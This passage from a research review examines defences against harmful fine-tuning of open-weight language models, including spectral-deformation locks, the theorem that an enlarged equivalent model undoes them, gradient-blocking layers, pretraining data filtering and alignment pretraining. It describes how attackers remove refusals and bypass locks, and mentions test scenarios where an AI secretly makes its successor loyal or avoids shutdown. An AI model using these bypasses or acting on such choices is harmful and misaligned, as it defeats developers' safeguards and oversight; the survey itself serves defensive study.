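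| Defence | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | Not in 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not in 510 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | Not in 510 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | Not in 510 | 66 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef ($\alpha$ = 10,000) | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

TAR, which its developers had trained against simulated attacks, looked strong at the lowest learning rate, with 31% accuracy after 510 steps. Raising the rate tenfold defeated it in 66 steps, or about 400 training examples. A model with filtered pretraining data lasted longest, but it too passed 60% accuracy after an average of 126 steps at the highest rate. Casper and colleagues likewise say that dozens of steps are typically enough to undo the best methods that developers apply after pretraining.

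With SpecDef at a factor of 10,000, every run collapsed at all five learning rates tested, usually within about ten steps. Accuracy on the biology questions stayed near or below the 25% expected from guessing. These tests mostly show that training breaks the model, rather than that the model learns slowly. The result is much the same for an attacker who wants a working model, but the evidence is therefore limited to the usual range of learning rates and at most a few hundred steps.

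Preventing fine-tuning from removing refusals required a larger factor. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful questions and answers, the undefended model gave harmful answers to over 60% of test questions after 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. At a factor of 10,000, only some runs collapsed. At one million, all runs collapsed, and a classifier flagged less than 5% of the answers as harmful. Intermediate figures are hard to interpret because the classifier sometimes flagged gibberish as harmful.

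The GPT-OSS-20B experiments used LoRA. Without SpecDef, harmful fine-tuning succeeded in 193 to 580 steps. With SpecDef applied to several layers at a factor of 10,000, every run collapsed.

They also tried three optimisers that take some account of curvature, and so should be well suited to overcoming a defence based on it. Sophia failed in every run at a factor of 1,000, and AdaHessian at 10,000. Muon did best, but also failed in every run at 100,000. These optimisers only approximate the curvature, apparently not well enough to handle such extreme differences.

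If the factor is too small, SpecDef may speed up an attack, because the inflated path learns quickly as long as the steps are not large enough to break the model. At Muon's highest learning rate, an attack using it took 316 steps on the untreated model and an average of 140 at a factor of 1,000, though the runs varied widely. The effect was clearest in a model already defended with RepNoise. At the lowest learning rate, under 10% of that model's answers were harmful after 2,597 steps of harmful fine-tuning. When SpecDef was added at a factor of 1,000, over 70% were harmful after 40 steps, and the model did not collapse. A developer would therefore have to test the exact combination it planned to release.

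TAR made the model noticeably less capable in ordinary use, but SpecDef had little effect. Its scores on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one point, even at a factor of one billion. This is expected, since the treated model computes the same function apart from rounding.

### A lock on all training

SpecDef impedes training on harmless examples as well as harmful ones. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper on the method by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, describes it as a global lock that makes training too slow and unstable for any new task. A hospital that wants to adapt a model to its records, or a user who wants to strengthen the refusals, faces the same obstacle as someone who wants to remove them. The developer cannot correct a released copy by further training either, but it can correct its own unlocked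 weights and publish a new locked version.

In terms of the stability-plasticity dilemma, this entrenches everything the model knows. That would remove a main reason many users choose an open-weight model. It may also harm people who never train the model. Rosati and colleagues tested quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, as a possible attack, and it immediately destroyed the treated model's numerical stability. Quantization is also a common way to run a large model on a small computer.

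A method that made only harmful fine-tuning hard would be much more useful. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyzed this idea for linear models in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is one million in the two-weight example. Their algorithm controls the condition numbers during pretraining to make a model hard to fine-tune on a harmful task while keeping it useful for others. They report that it was effective on linear models and some deep networks.

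A lock can be selective because curvature depends on the data as well as the weights. Suppose a linear model receives three features, and the developer has multiplied the scale of the first by 1,000. If harmful examples vary only in the first and second features, the curvatures along those features are one million and 1. If harmless examples vary only in the second and third, both curvatures are 1 and training is fast. Harmful and harmless examples are unlikely to separate this clearly in a language model. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical fine-tuning overlapped heavily in the directions where weight changes had large effects, which suggests that a selective lock would also slow some harmless fine-tuning.

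### What it costs to undo the lock

The most important result in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* applies to the whole approach, not just SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues prove it in two parts.

In a feed-forward network, where signals pass through the layers in order, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. This result holds if the inputs are limited in size, the fixed functions between the weight matrices do not magnify differences by much, and the first two derivatives of those functions are also limited. It extends to transformers under some further technical assumptions.

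Then they show what an attacker needs in order to reverse such a change. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in any of the model's weight matrices. An attacker who knows how can build an equivalent model, about $k$ times as large, whose largest singular value is only

$$M^{1/k}$$

For $M$ equal to one million, doubling the model's size reduces this to 1,000, tripling it to 100, and increasing it sixfold to 10. The developer can choose a larger $M$, but must square it to make the attacker double $k$. The $k$ the attacker needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$, and the number format used to store the weights limits how large $M$ can be.

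The team measured the resources needed to undo the treatment on SmolLM2-360M, a small open-weight model. They treated every layer except a few, such as the output layer. Before treatment, ten steps of fine-tuning removed the model's refusals. Undoing a factor of 100,000 required a model about four times the size of the treated one, and undoing a factor of ten million required one about ten times the size. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the average time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. When the team treated a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the required increase in size was very small even for a factor of one billion.

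A tenfold increase in size would be a nuisance for anyone fine-tuning a larger model. Someone who could just afford to fine-tune 8 billion weights would need the hardware for 80 billion. But this only multiplies a low cost by a fixed factor, and the result is still far below the cost of pretraining.

The theorem gives an amount of resources that is enough to guarantee that the attack is possible, so an attack that needs fewer may exist. Rosati and colleagues consider that unlikely for the general class of methods. They acknowledge, however, that SpecDef does not hide its changes to the model, so an attacker who recognises them has an easier way around the defence. They saw little point in disguising the changes because the general attack would work anyway.

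### Accidents and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two settings for such a lock. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat it, and the aim is to prevent accidents, such as a business weakening a model's refusals while training it on customer emails. In the security regime, attackers with varying skill and money are trying to defeat it. Rosati and colleagues claim the lock has practical value in the safety regime but rule out a guarantee in the security regime.

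This is a sensible division, but with a lock on all training, the safety regime is less secure than it sounds. The business in the example wants to train the model and has no wish to remove its refusals, but the lock stops it. It can give up, choose a different model or look for a way to unlock this one. If somebody publishes a convenient unlocking program, unlocking may be the easiest option. The lock would then have given an honest user a reason to behave like an attacker. A selective lock would avoid this, because a user whose training works has no reason to remove the lock.

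SpecDef is better suited to narrower uses. Some organisations may want to release a model for others to run and inspect but not adapt, and some users may want a copy that their own staff can't retrain by mistake.

In the security regime, the lock adds work for attackers who lack skill or computing power. Rosati and colleagues do not expect it to stop a state that is developing weapons. The lock also does not prevent other kinds of misuse, because it leaves the model's answers unchanged. Jailbreak prompts work as well as before, and an attacker can use the answers to train another model without the lock.

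### The same answers at different speeds

Later work by members of the same group extends the argument to methods that try to remove harmful information. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show that a model that contains no information about a task need not be slow to learn it.

Their simplest example is a model that should answer $+1$ to the input $+1$ and $-1$ to the input $-1$. It multiplies the input by a single weight $a$, which is 0 at release. The model then answers 0 to everything, so its answers contain no information about the task. With squared error and a learning rate of 1, one step of gradient descent takes $a$ to 1, and the model answers both inputs correctly.

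If we replace $a$ with a product $a \times b$, the learning speed depends on $b$, as in the earlier example of two multiplied weights. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the model still learns in one step, but with both at 0, the slopes are zero and gradient descent never changes either weight. This is no real obstacle to an attacker, who can change the weights by other means before training.

An experiment with Pythia-160M, a small research model, shows that the number of training steps can be a misleading measure of how hard a model is to train. The team added a small classifier for news stories, released it in a state that gave the same answer to every story, and multiplied one of its frozen matrices by a factor $s$. With $s = 1$, the classifier reached 70% accuracy after a median of one step. With $s = 0.02$ it took 306 steps, and with $s = 0.015$ it did not reach 70% within 500. But shrinking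 the matrix has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $s^2$, so an attacker could restore the original speed at $s = 0.02$ by raising the learning rate 2,500-fold.

The paper reports a similar effect after unlearning in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model trained to lose its ability to recognise two categories of news. In one run, relearning them took 280 steps, compared with 25 when the weights were first rescaled in a way that left every answer unchanged. The paper reports that the apparent advantage of a much larger model with filtered pretraining data also depended on such a rescaling.

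If a guarantee depends only on what a model computes or what information it contains, it must also hold for the fastest-learning model with the same properties. Developers who test a defence by counting training steps from the released weights, with one optimiser and one range of learning rates, can greatly overstate its protection, and this caveat applies to SpecDef's good results too. Rosati and colleagues add that a real certificate would have to limit an attacker's progress throughout training, which neither the curvature at release nor the earlier bounds can do. They cite another of their papers, from July 2026, that offers guarantees for particular kinds of data, but under stated assumptions about the attack.

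### Methods outside the theorem

The limit applies to defences that work by slowing convergence. Other kinds of defence might escape it. Rosati and colleagues suggest several as directions for research, and most would involve releasing something other than a plain file of weights that anyone can open and edit. With hardware attestation, a chip proves that it is running approved software. With functional encryption, a user can compute certain results from encrypted data without being able to read the data. The team also mentions compiling a model into a form that is harder to alter.

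Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, published in August, show what a protected component could add. They insert a fixed layer after the last layer of the model. When the internal activity for a training example resembles that of known harmful examples, the layer blocks the slope from passing back to the earlier weights, so those weights learn nothing from the example. A second component restores the forward signal, which keeps the model's answers almost the same. For a row of activity $h$, the blocking layer computes

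$$O(h) = (h W h^{\top})\,h$$

with a fixed matrix $W$ chosen so that $hW$ is close to zero for harmful examples. Every term in the slope contains $hW$ or its counterpart $hW^{\top}$, so the slope is close to zero too. In six combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release. On harder data, the layer also blocked more of the safe examples.

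This is closer to a real synapse than SpecDef, because it makes the model resist some kinds of training and accept others. But Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected component, and they tested only small attacks with around a hundred harmful examples. In practice, the blocking also relies on a threshold applied during gradient computation, which makes it part of the training procedure. The attacker controls that procedure in an ordinary open-weight release, so the method needs some form of encryption or special hardware to keep the component in place.

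Rescaling also cannot supply facts that a model never learned. If an attacker needs knowledge that is neither in the weights nor easy to derive from them, faster training does not help until the attacker finds the right data.

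## Experiments on what a model learns first

If consolidation works in artificial networks as it does in synapses, what a network learns over a long period should outlast what it learns briefly at the end. In a language model, the long period is pretraining and the brief one is usually safety training. Developers might therefore leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, or teach safe behaviour during pretraining instead of afterwards. Leaving knowledge out has produced the most durable safeguard so far for open-weight models, but it lasts because the model never saw the relevant text, not because of consolidation. Safe behaviour learned in pretraining survives harmless fine-tuning better than safe behaviour taught afterwards, but there is little evidence that it stops an attacker.

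In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens before any fine-tuning. The main fine-tuning stage used about 4 billion tokens, and only 7% of its conversations were safety examples.

### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this imbalance explains why safety training is so easy to undo. They use the term elasticity for the tendency of a safety-trained model to return, when fine-tuned further, to the behaviour it had after pretraining.

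This argument treats the model as a compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits, because a token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. Lowering the loss on a dataset therefore means the model can compress it into fewer bits. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so fitting one dataset better can leave less capacity for the others.

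Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller safety data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new examples. Ji and colleagues derive how the compression of the two older sets changes as the new one grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates for the pretraining and safety data, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the safety data, the new examples change the safety data's compression rate roughly a thousand times as much as the pretraining data's. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiff spring less than the soft one. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness.

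Unlike a spring or a synapse with slow hidden variables, a stored model does not return to an earlier state by itself. Elasticity is only the claim that further training tends to move it back.

The proof also assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for much of the total. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. A more serious problem here is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so their order has no effect. Real training goes through the datasets one after another, and the latest usually has more influence than its size would suggest, which is why catastrophic forgetting normally destroys what the model learned earlier. The theorem therefore gives a reason to think that the amount of training on a dataset matters, but it cannot show that a model retains something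 better because it learned it first.

### Tests of a return to pretraining

In one of two tests of elasticity, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a copy of each model after each part. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. This fits a pull towards pretraining, but it would also happen if the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

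The other experiment is closer to an attack. The team trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but became unsafe faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. Safety fell quickly at first, then more slowly. The team found the same pattern using positive and negative film reviews instead of safe and unsafe answers.

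A fast fall is unsurprising, because a firmly trained refusal produces a large first gradient. The lower end point is harder to explain by the size of that gradient. It is also the opposite of what happens in the cascade model, where a longer period of learning takes longer to undo. If the result holds generally, extending ordinary safety training does not consolidate what the model has learned.

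Elasticity seemed to grow with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost their safe behaviour faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern with more pretraining, in copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. But larger models may learn *any* new behaviour from fewer examples, which would also make the initial loss faster. A useful control would be to train the models towards a behaviour that is equally unlikely at the start but rare in pretraining text. The TinyLlama comparison also covers a narrow range, since even the first copy had finished two thirds of its pretraining. The team acknowledges that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically across all of pretraining and alignment.

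Bach and colleagues later measured the pull toward the pretrained version more directly. They fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions and measured how far each model's predictions diverged from those of its pretrained and safety-trained versions, with zero meaning that the predictions matched. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the examples with the largest gradients, rather than those with moderate gradients, left it closer to the pretrained version (0.14 instead of 0.18) and further from the safety-trained one (0.25 instead of 0.17). Llama-3.1-8B moved in the same directions, but even with the largest gradients it stayed much closer to the safety-trained version (0.14) than to the pretrained one (0.51).

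In parts of the last layer, the large gradients also pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. The middle layers showed no such effect. So some of the damage from fine-tuning looks like a return to pretraining, though the word "elastic" suggests a larger effect.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If what a model learns in pretraining is the hardest to remove, it makes sense not to teach it what the developer would later have to suppress. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biological knowledge related to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only how the training data was filtered.

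The main filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text and 9% of the text for a final, higher-quality stage. In a labelled sample, the filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but roughly half of those it flagged were harmless. A weaker version therefore used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents from the final stage, and restored about half of them. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. This rules out the amount of training as an explanation for the results.

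The team measured the knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice questions on biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these, far above chance, so the team removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43%, the strongly filtered one 35% and the weakly filtered one 34%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones scored at chance.

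Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weakly filtered model scored one point lower than the unfiltered one on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and slightly higher on three tests of language and common sense. However, these models are weak for their size because the team could afford far less training than commercial developers. Filtering might reduce a stronger model's abilities in ways that these tests could not detect.

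O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this attack much better than models that had received circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, because those models had never learned the dangerous material.

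Ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider this much of an obstacle and expect the data to be the harder part. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests, which contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for truly dangerous material.

A filtered model can also get the missing knowledge from outside its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the summary. A search tool can supply information in much the same way, though the team points out that a person could use the tool directly.

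They also tried replacing the missing information with false information, by adding rewritten papers full of errors to the last stage of pretraining. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but on other measures it raised the models' scores more often than it lowered them, perhaps because the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Models trained without the false papers were at least as hard to attack.

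### Why a retest took only 126 steps

When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the strongly filtered model, it passed their target of 60% after an average of 126 steps. This does not contradict the 10,000-step result, because the two attacks had different aims.

| | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Scientific text on the subject | 1,020 questions from WMDP itself |
| Amount per step | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
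| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 or 0.00003 |
| Questions scored | Those without known shortcuts, and a version without answer options | 255 held-out questions, shortcuts included |
| Result | Withstood 10,000 steps | 62% after 126 steps at the higher rate, 48% after 510 at the lower |

The most important difference is probably the training data. The original attack tested whether a model could learn a field by reading its papers. The retest trained the model on questions from the test and then scored it on others from the same source. About 32% of the full test consists of the shortcut questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed. A model that learned to answer all of these correctly but did not improve on the rest would score about 55%, most of the way to 60%. How much of the actual gain came from shortcuts is unknown, and a thousand expert questions also contain real facts the model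 could have learned.

The target was high in one sense, since even the unfiltered model scored only 53% on the full test before any attack. The 126 training steps that reached 62% in the retest therefore did more than restore what the filter had removed.

The learning rate also mattered. At the lower rate, the model's score rose only from 41% to 48% in 510 steps. An attacker would try several rates, so the faster result is the relevant one for this attack. It shows that 10,000 steps is not a general measure of the model's resistance, as Rosati and colleagues' later work on rescaled weights also suggests. But it does not show that about 750 questions can replace the scientific literature, and a high WMDP score falls far short of the ability to make a weapon.

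### Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

Filtering works less well against bad behaviour than against specific knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of web text. They gave every model the usual instruction tuning, including refusals, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. After instruction tuning, every model refused almost all harmful requests, but differences between the models appeared after the mathematics fine-tuning.

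| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text and harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The same with warning tags added | About 8% |

The rewritten text presented sensitive subjects in forms such as a conversation between a parent and a child about a photograph of a lynching. For the refusals, the team turned the worst web pages into dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request, and for the moral education data, it turned those dialogues into articles. The tags were special tokens that the team scattered through harmful passages. A program can also use them to steer the model away from continuations that are likely to produce the tag, but anyone running a downloaded model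 can leave that program out.

Removing all harmful text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model has to see harmful material to learn how to respond to it. This seems plausible, and it fits the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*. Growing a particular virus requires precise facts from a few documents, while agreeing to help with a harmful request requires very little knowledge, and a model can pick that up almost anywhere.

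The experiments in *Safety Pretraining* used harmless fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues instead fine-tuned two of Maini's models on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers, for about 1,200 steps. One model had been pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to the fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained a series of harmful examples. This is the most direct evidence on harmful fine-tuning, and it is discouraging, but the models are small and the comparison does not separate the effects of refusals, moral education and tags.

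Tice and colleagues studied a different disposition, an AI assistant's tendency to deceive, seek power or avoid being shut down. They wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The team then added to the pretraining text millions of synthetic documents in which AI systems face such situations and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

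Before any fine-tuning, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. It also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the team had written no documents, so the model had not just memorised the answers. Filtering out most discussion of AI had a smaller effect, lowering the rates to 31% and 22% respectively. The benefit of the good examples lasted through fine-tuning on more than two million conversations and a further stage of preference training. When both models had received this same training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four points.

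The good behaviour also persisted through further harmless fine-tuning, where Tice and colleagues saw no elastic reversion. Another of their results fits poorly with elasticity. Before fine-tuning, a model trained on extra documents about *misaligned* AI was more misaligned than the ordinary model, but after fine-tuning it was less misaligned. A simple pull back towards pretraining would have kept it more misaligned.

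Alignment pretraining did not help against emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that training on a narrow task can cause. This was the study's closest test of harmful fine-tuning. The scenarios are also simple two-way choices, and the team trained only one model of each kind, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Early training or more training

These results could mean that a disposition lasts because the model learned it early, or because the model practised it more. Maini and colleagues compared warning tags introduced in pretraining with the same kind of tags introduced only in instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the attack success rate was about 8% with the pretraining tags and 30% with the instruction-tuning tags. However, pretraining contains far more text to tag, so the models differed in how much they practised as well as when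 they started.

Tice and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They gave one model good examples throughout its training and gave others roughly a tenth as much, about 500 million tokens, near the end. One of these received the examples in the last 9% of training before fine-tuning, and another in the last 1%. Before fine-tuning, the examples had a larger effect the later they came. After fine-tuning, the model that received examples throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that received them in the last 1%.

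Ten times as much data, most of it much earlier, therefore gave an advantage of two points. A strong version of the consolidation view would predict a much larger one. Even those two points may be due to the amount of data rather than its timing. This result is useful to developers, who can add such examples to an existing model without repeating its pretraining.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026) supports the same conclusion. It uses a small safety-pretrained model to teach ordinarily pretrained models of equal or larger size, and reports that the students became more robust to later fine-tuning. If a finished model can acquire this robustness from a teacher, a model does not have to learn a safe disposition first for it to last longer.

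### Missing knowledge and protected dispositions

Consolidation concerns what a network has stored, so it makes sense to ask how hard a refusal is to overwrite. The question doesn't apply to knowledge that the filter removed, because the network never stored it. An attacker who fine-tunes a filtered model is teaching it something new, at whatever speed the model normally learns.

Pretraining seems to consolidate knowledge fairly well, in the loose sense that brief fine-tuning rarely erases it. This is often bad for safety, because dangerous knowledge outlasts safety training, much as a conditioned fear can outlast extinction training. More durable pretraining would also make that knowledge harder for the developer to remove.

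An attacker who wants to fill a gap in a model's knowledge needs accurate text on the subject, either to train on or to put in the prompt. Reversing a disposition takes only examples of the behavior the attacker wants, and ten were enough to remove many of Llama-2's refusals. No one has yet shown that instilling a disposition in pretraining greatly increases the number of harmful examples needed to reverse it.
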